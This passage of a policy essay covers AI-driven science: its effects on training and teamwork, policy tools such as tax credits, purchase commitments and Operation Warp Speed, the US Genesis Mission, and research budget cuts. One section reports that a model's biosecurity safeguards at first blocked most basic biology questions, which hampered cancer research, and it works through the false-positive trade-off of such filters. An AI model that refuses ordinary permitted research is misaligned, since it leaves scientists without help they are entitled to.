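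The effect on training is more serious. Jeannot, who works at the French computing institute Inria, compares AI-driven science with the factories that replaced craftsmen. Doctoral students learn from their supervisors which questions are worth asking and when to distrust a result, and nobody can fully write this down. If AI does in hours what takes a student three years, a university may hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output would rise at first, but decades later there may be too few experts left to notice when the AI is wrong.

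AI can already do some research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem about how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers. But Wen and colleagues also say that their field has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. As long as that is true, AI can do a lot of research without replacing anyone.

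There are early signs that scientists are changing how they work together. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) analyzed statements of who did what in 117,211 papers published in PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people took part in each activity than earlier trends would predict, especially in planning, carrying out and writing up the research. Each researcher also did fewer kinds of tasks and shared fewer of them with co-authors.

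A team of six might once have put three people on each of six activities, so that each member did three on average. If each activity now needs only two people, each member does two on average. The team may publish just as much, but its students see less of how a study fits together.

The changes were concentrated in new teams and were much smaller in groups that had always worked together. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but it became available to every team at the same time, so Bianchini and Coroama had no unaffected group to compare with. There were also other changes after 2022, including the end of most pandemic research.

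### Misuse of biological tools

A model that helps a biologist find a treatment may also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Discovery carries more of this risk than cost-cutting, because a customer service chatbot doesn't need to know any biology. The risk falls on everyone, including people who may wait decades for the resulting drugs.

Anthropic concluded that its Claude Fable 5 model could give a bad actor "significant uplift", meaning substantial help, and added strict safeguards, Bettelheim reports. The safeguards at first blocked most basic biology questions, which Pierson notes made the model far less useful for cancer research than older, weaker models. Anthropic said the limits were temporary.

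Most of the questions such filters block are harmless, because dangerous ones are rare. Out of a million biology questions, perhaps 100 come from people with bad intentions. A filter that stops 99 percent of those, and wrongly stops only 1 percent of the rest, blocks 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A looser filter would block fewer scientists but let more dangerous questions through.

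Developers can reduce this conflict by giving the full model only to laboratories that prove their identity and purpose, and the limited one to everyone else. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen their customers and orders, which works no matter which AI a customer used. Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent safety tests for the most advanced models, and would let governments block or recall dangerous ones.

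Checking users puts small laboratories in poor countries at a disadvantage, because they can't prove their identity as easily as a well-known American university can. Days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, probably because of cyberattacks rather than biology, and Anthropic responded by shutting the model down for a time. A lasting rule of that kind would shut out most of the world's scientists, including many who study the diseases that drug companies neglect.

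## Can governments and funders change the direction?

Governments have changed the direction of innovation before, usually by making one technology more expensive than another or by promising to pay for a particular result. Steering AI is harder because the same general-purpose model can be used for both discovery and cost-cutting, so a tax or subsidy on the model affects both. Paying for a result avoids that problem. The United States, Britain and the European Union also fund AI for science directly, but they spend little compared with AI companies, and some of the American money is taken from other research funding.

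### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested whether fuel prices change what the car industry invents. They collected patents from 80 countries over several decades and classed those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty.

Fuel prices and clean patents could rise together for unrelated reasons, such as a breakthrough in batteries, so the economists calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. Hémous (2024), one of these economists, explains in the lecture *Green Innovation* that this price is an average over 25 countries, with more weight on those where the firm held more patents before the study began. These are probably the countries where it sells most. Suppose petrol prices rise 10 percent in Germany alone. A firm with 70 percent of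 its weight on Germany faces a 7 percent rise, and a firm with 10 percent faces a 1 percent rise. A battery breakthrough would affect both firms, so it couldn't explain why the first one moved further toward clean cars.

Firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Hémous's figures imply that a 10 percent higher price goes with about 7 percent fewer purely dirty patents. The number of patents for making combustion engines more efficient didn't clearly change. Firms also tended to stay with whatever they had worked on before, so a push toward clean cars could keep having an effect after it ended.

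A fuel tax favours electric cars because they don't burn petrol. The nearest thing to petrol in AI is computing power, but protein laboratories and call centres both use it. Taxing it could hurt discovery more than cost-cutting. In the earlier comparison of two products, the developer gained $64 million from a support chatbot and $18 million from a drug-target model. If a tax added $20 million to the cost of each, the developer would still profit from the chatbot but would lose money on the drug-target model.

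### Tax credits for rare diseases

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 was meant to steer drug companies toward diseases they were neglecting. Companies had brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the previous ten years. The Act gave them a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials, and seven years in which nobody else could sell the same drug for the same disease. From 1984, a disease counted as rare if fewer than 200,000 Americans had it.

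In *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, Yin (2006) compared trials for diseases that qualified for the Orphan Drug Act's incentives with trials for uncommon diseases that didn't. The Act raised the annual number of new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68 percent. For the rarest diseases, the increase lasted only a few years, probably because companies tested drugs they had already developed and shelved, and then stopped.

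The table shows why a tax credit does little for the rarest diseases. It assumes that trials cost $100 million and defines income as sales minus all other costs.

| Expected income from the drug ($ million) | Profit without the credit ($ million) | Profit with the credit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −70 | −20 |
| 70 | −30 | +20 |
| 150 | +50 | +100 |

The credit leads to a new drug only in the middle row. In the last row, the company receives $50 million for a drug it would have developed anyway, which the 200,000 limit is supposed to prevent.

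Companies got around the limit by dividing common diseases into narrow types, each with fewer than 200,000 patients, and claiming the credit for those. Some of this was medically justified, since different types of a disease can need different drugs. But Yin found that companies did it most for diseases slightly above the limit, and that doctors prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the number of patients with the approved conditions would explain. About a quarter of the trials the Act generated were for diseases that companies had divided artificially.

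This is a warning for anyone who wants to subsidise discovery uses of AI. Companies exploited the definition even though patients are fairly easy to count. Deciding whether a drug company's trial-report software is for discovery or cost-cutting is much harder, and a bank could probably describe part of its software budget as research too. AI may also make the old problem worse. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind expect AI to identify treatments for ever smaller groups of patients. More of those groups would fall below 200,000 patients.

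The Act also did nothing to keep prices down. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* describes markets so small that companies often face little competition even after their legal protection ends.

### Paying for vaccines

In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) points out that a tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't change the income from a drug. The credit therefore does little for patients who can't pay. An advance purchase commitment raises that income.

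In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. To qualify, a company had to promise to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund paid an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the company's doses, and only for doses it delivered. A company's share of the fund matched its share of the target of 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year, or 15 percent, could earn $225 million.

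More than 150 million children had received the vaccine by 2020. Michael Kremer, the economist who worked on India's monsoon forecasts, helped develop the idea of the commitment. He and two colleagues estimated that the vaccine had saved about 700,000 lives. But GSK and Pfizer had already developed their vaccines, mainly for richer countries, so the commitment led them to build enough capacity to supply poor countries, not to invent a vaccine.

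A promise to pay for a result is a much weaker incentive when the result is years away. Suppose a government commits to pay $2 billion for a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease by an agreed amount. A laboratory that starts today has an 8 percent chance of success after twelve years, and it values money a year from now at 10 percent less than money today. To that laboratory the offer is worth 0.08 × $2 billion ÷ 1.1¹² = $51 million, which wouldn't pay for the trials. Grants are therefore usually better for early research, with purchase commitments more useful in the final stages.

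Operation Warp Speed, the US covid vaccine programme of 2020, combined several kinds of payment. It gave Moderna about $1 billion for development and trials. It gave Pfizer no development money but agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked. It also paid companies to start manufacturing before the trials had finished, which risked wasting the doses but saved months. By the end of the year the government had committed about $18 billion to several vaccines based on different methods. If six vaccines each have an independent 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 percent.

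Moderna and government scientists settled the design of their covid vaccine in January 2020, without today's AI, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The remaining steps took eleven months, until regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Warp Speed is strong evidence that governments can shorten those steps if they're willing to pay. However, covid was spreading so fast that trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the groups. An Alzheimer's trial, however well funded, has to wait for a slow disease to progress.

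None of these vaccine payments depended on how companies made their vaccines. A government that pays for a result can let companies decide whether AI helps, and it doesn't have to sort AI into good and bad kinds.

### The new national programmes

The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the largest national programme for AI in science. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Productivity would have to grow by about 7 percent a year to do that, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has been falling by about 5 percent a year.

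The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, leads the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have added $2.5 billion, mostly as computing power and access to their models. The total is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in ten weeks of 2026.

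Research teams apply to the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission for grants, and the winners also get AI models, software for running AI agents and time on the department's supercomputers. In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects, 168 led by universities and 19 by companies, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). By October there were 297. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total. One project will make a database of RNA shapes five times larger, and another will build a computer simulation of an experimental fusion reactor. Most teams have had only a few months, so it's too early to judge their science.

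The mission is a government programme designed to speed up science, but it also funds work to cut costs. Its largest award in July, $60 million over three years, is meant to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that the department wants to cut the operating costs of reactors by more than half. This is probably cost-cutting by any definition, since electricity is an existing product and staff are a large part of what a nuclear plant costs to run. Other goals include faster permits and digital copies of old nuclear records.

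IFP also thinks 26 goals are too many. It points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the White House compared the mission, had one. A project with a measurable goal is easier to judge and to defend in Congress. But cutting the list would disappoint some laboratories and the politicians who represent their states.

Congress has been cautious. Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office. A Senate committee has proposed about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, says funding limits what it can do. Congress has until 11 December to agree on a budget.

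Britain's AI for Science Strategy, published in November 2025, is much smaller, at up to £137 million. Its first goal is to cut the time it takes to get a drug ready for trials to 100 days or less by 2030. If that now takes four and a half years, reaching the goal would bring the first drugs to patients about four years sooner, but it wouldn't make them any more likely to work. A separate British project, OpenBind, started with £8 million and plans to measure how 500,000 potential drug molecules attach to proteins, about 20 times as many as scientists worldwide had measured in the previous 50 years.

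In the same month, the European Union launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. It is meant to be a virtual institute that pools researchers, data and computing power from many countries. The European Commission also set aside €600 million to give scientists access to powerful computers.

### Which tool removes which obstacle

Each tool helps only if it removes what is holding research up. Tomašev and colleagues write that unless laboratories and trials grow too, automated ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". They cite an estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled about every nine years. They work for a company that sells AI, so their emphasis on AI's limits is more convincing than it would be from a critic.

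| Tool | Obstacle it removes | Example | What officials have to define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | The results help others more than the investor | Genesis Mission | Which projects deserve money |
| Public supercomputers | Universities can't afford enough chips | Genesis Mission, RAISE | Who gets time on them |
| Shared datasets | No company wants to pay for data that rivals will use | OpenBind | What to measure |
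| Tax credits | Trials cost too much for a small market | Orphan Drug Act | Which spending qualifies |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | The people who need the product can't pay | Pneumococcal vaccine | What the product must do |
| Paying for trials and factories early | Companies wait for one step to end before risking money on the next | Operation Warp Speed | Which disease matters enough |
| Shared clinical trials | Each trial has to find its own patients | RECOVERY | Which treatments to include |

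Shared datasets may be the best use of funding. The public database used to train AlphaFold began in the 1970s at Brookhaven, a Department of Energy laboratory. Nobody could have predicted AlphaFold then, but biologists agreed that protein shapes were worth keeping in one place, and the collection was useful long before AI. IFP recommends that Genesis concentrate on data that only the government's large instruments can produce, and be careful about building models, since companies already build good ones.

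Public computing power helps most in fields such as mathematics and weather forecasting. The Department of Energy is adding three AI supercomputers: Lux, built with the chip maker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, built with Nvidia and Oracle (DOE Office of Science, 2026). They give university scientists computing power they couldn't buy themselves.

Faster trials would help all drugs, whether or not AI played a part in developing them. In March 2020 British researchers started RECOVERY, a single trial of several covid treatments in ordinary hospitals. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap old steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Such trials are efficient partly because several drugs can share one comparison group. If four drugs each need 500 patients and a comparison group of another 500, four separate trials need 4,000 patients, while a shared one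 needs 2,500. Companies rarely organise such trials because they don't want their drugs tested alongside a rival's, so a government or charity usually has to do it.

### Nine policies for workers, and the replies

Acemoglu and colleagues, who want to steer AI toward tools that make workers' skills more valuable, suggest nine directions for policy:

- Health care and education: use public buying power to favour tools that help nurses and teachers. US government insurance pays 43 percent of the country's health spending, and governments pay 92 percent of spending on schools.
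- Government expertise: create a federal team that advises agencies on AI.
- Grants: fund research into how people and AI work together, since some combinations do worse than either alone.
- Competitions: offer prizes for good results, without prescribing a design.
- Taxes: tax hiring and training people at the same rate as buying equipment and software.
- Competition law: stop the largest AI companies from buying or undercutting firms that try something different.
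- Worker voice: give unions and other groups a say in how employers use AI.
- Expertise theft: change the law so that people have more control when companies train AI on their work.
- Licensing: relax rules that stop, for example, a nurse with good AI tools from doing some of a doctor's work.

Electronic health records are the best evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly. In 2009, when about 10 percent of US hospitals had them, Congress passed a law that rewarded hospitals for adopting them and later penalised those that didn't. Within a decade nearly all had them. But many doctors have complained ever since about the hours they spend typing, so fast adoption doesn't guarantee that a tool improves the work.

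Acemoglu and colleagues also think federal spending on AI research, nearly $3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, is enough to make a difference. Anthropic now spends that much on computing in four weeks. Federal money could still matter in areas that companies ignore, but it can't outweigh what companies spend.

Joshua Gans's main objection is that nobody can say what these policies are supposed to promote. Gans sees a contradiction in defining "pro-worker" AI as AI that makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage partly because few people have it, so a tool that gives it to more people can lower its price. Relaxing licences, for example, would help nurses but reduce doctors' pay. Gans also calls the policies unobjectionable ideas with no obvious link to any cause of bias in AI. That is fair for several of them, but the tax proposal follows directly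 from the finding that the US taxes wages more heavily than software, and competition law is a reasonable response to a market that a few companies dominate.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, adds that officials can't foresee what a technology will do to jobs. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and kept their tellers. Spreadsheets created work for financial analysts, and GPS made ride-hailing possible. Later events make the cash machine example stronger, because US banks have since cut many teller jobs as customers moved to their phones. A forecast that tellers would keep their jobs, or that they would lose them, would have been wrong at some point.

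Much of this criticism doesn't apply to funding science. A government that pays for a malaria vaccine doesn't need to know whether the vaccine will create jobs, and the spillovers from research are the kind of market failure that Gans requires to justify intervention. AEI itself accepts that government can pay for education and training, which have spillovers too.

But part of the criticism still applies, because officials who fund science have to guess which fields will be productive, and companies may know better. Any policy that rewards a label also runs into the definition problem, as happened with rare diseases. Grants to scientists, public datasets and payments for results mostly avoid that problem, but a tax credit for "discovery AI" wouldn't. A rule that held back office software for the sake of science would be even more open to criticism, because officials would have to forecast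 the value of everything they delayed.

### Does AI money come out of other science?

Government spending on AI in science does not increase total research funding if the money comes from other laboratories. Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum warn in *Charting a Course for AI in Science* that money is flowing to AI-driven research while funding for other research is under threat. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 58 percent of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37 percent a year earlier, but only 27 percent thought they had enough training. Only 22 percent of American respondents expected the tools to improve the quality of their work.

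The clearest example is the White House budget request for 2027, which would cut the DOE Office of Science, a major funder of US physics and chemistry, by $1.1 billion to $7.1 billion, with AI among its priorities. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities and scientific societies that receive this money, calculated how research grants would change under that budget.

| Research field | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Change (%) |
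|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and environmental systems | 255 | 29 | −89 |
| Computer science | 85 | 51 | −40 |
| Materials science | 466 | 293 | −37 |
| Fusion | 344 | 432 | +26 |
| All major programmes | 2,637 | 1,747 | −34 |

The coalition supports Genesis and wants $400 million for AI research, but without cuts to existing long-term work. Funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research in most fields, would fall from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The article quotes a policy expert at Vanderbilt University who welcomed the Genesis grants but worried about the accompanying cuts.

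AI isn't to blame for all of this. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, notes that the president had asked for a similar cut of 14 percent the year before, when Genesis didn't yet exist. The $1.2 billion for AI and quantum computing would have come from unspent money for hydrogen projects, not from the Office of Science. Congress also seems unlikely to accept the deepest cuts. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that the Senate wants modest increases for the National Science Foundation and for NASA's science, though the House doesn't.

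The evidence is better for a smaller shift inside a fairly constant budget. IFP found that most of the money for the early Genesis awards came from the department's regular budget, including money that had funded ongoing work at the Office of Science. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that the mission is diverting research funds. But if the budget doesn't grow, a new programme has to displace something. "We can't abandon the rest of science", one observer told the journalist Adrian Cho when the department created separate offices for AI and fusion in late 2025.

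Moving money to an AI project makes sense if it would produce more than the work it replaces, but not if that work produces the data AI needs. The US Department of Energy's 2027 budget request would close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, whose instruments record how clouds form and how much sunlight they reflect. It would also cut the department's climate modelling by 76 percent and focus much of the rest on "harnessing AI". The most promising AI climate models use a neural network to simulate clouds, which can only learn from measurements like these.
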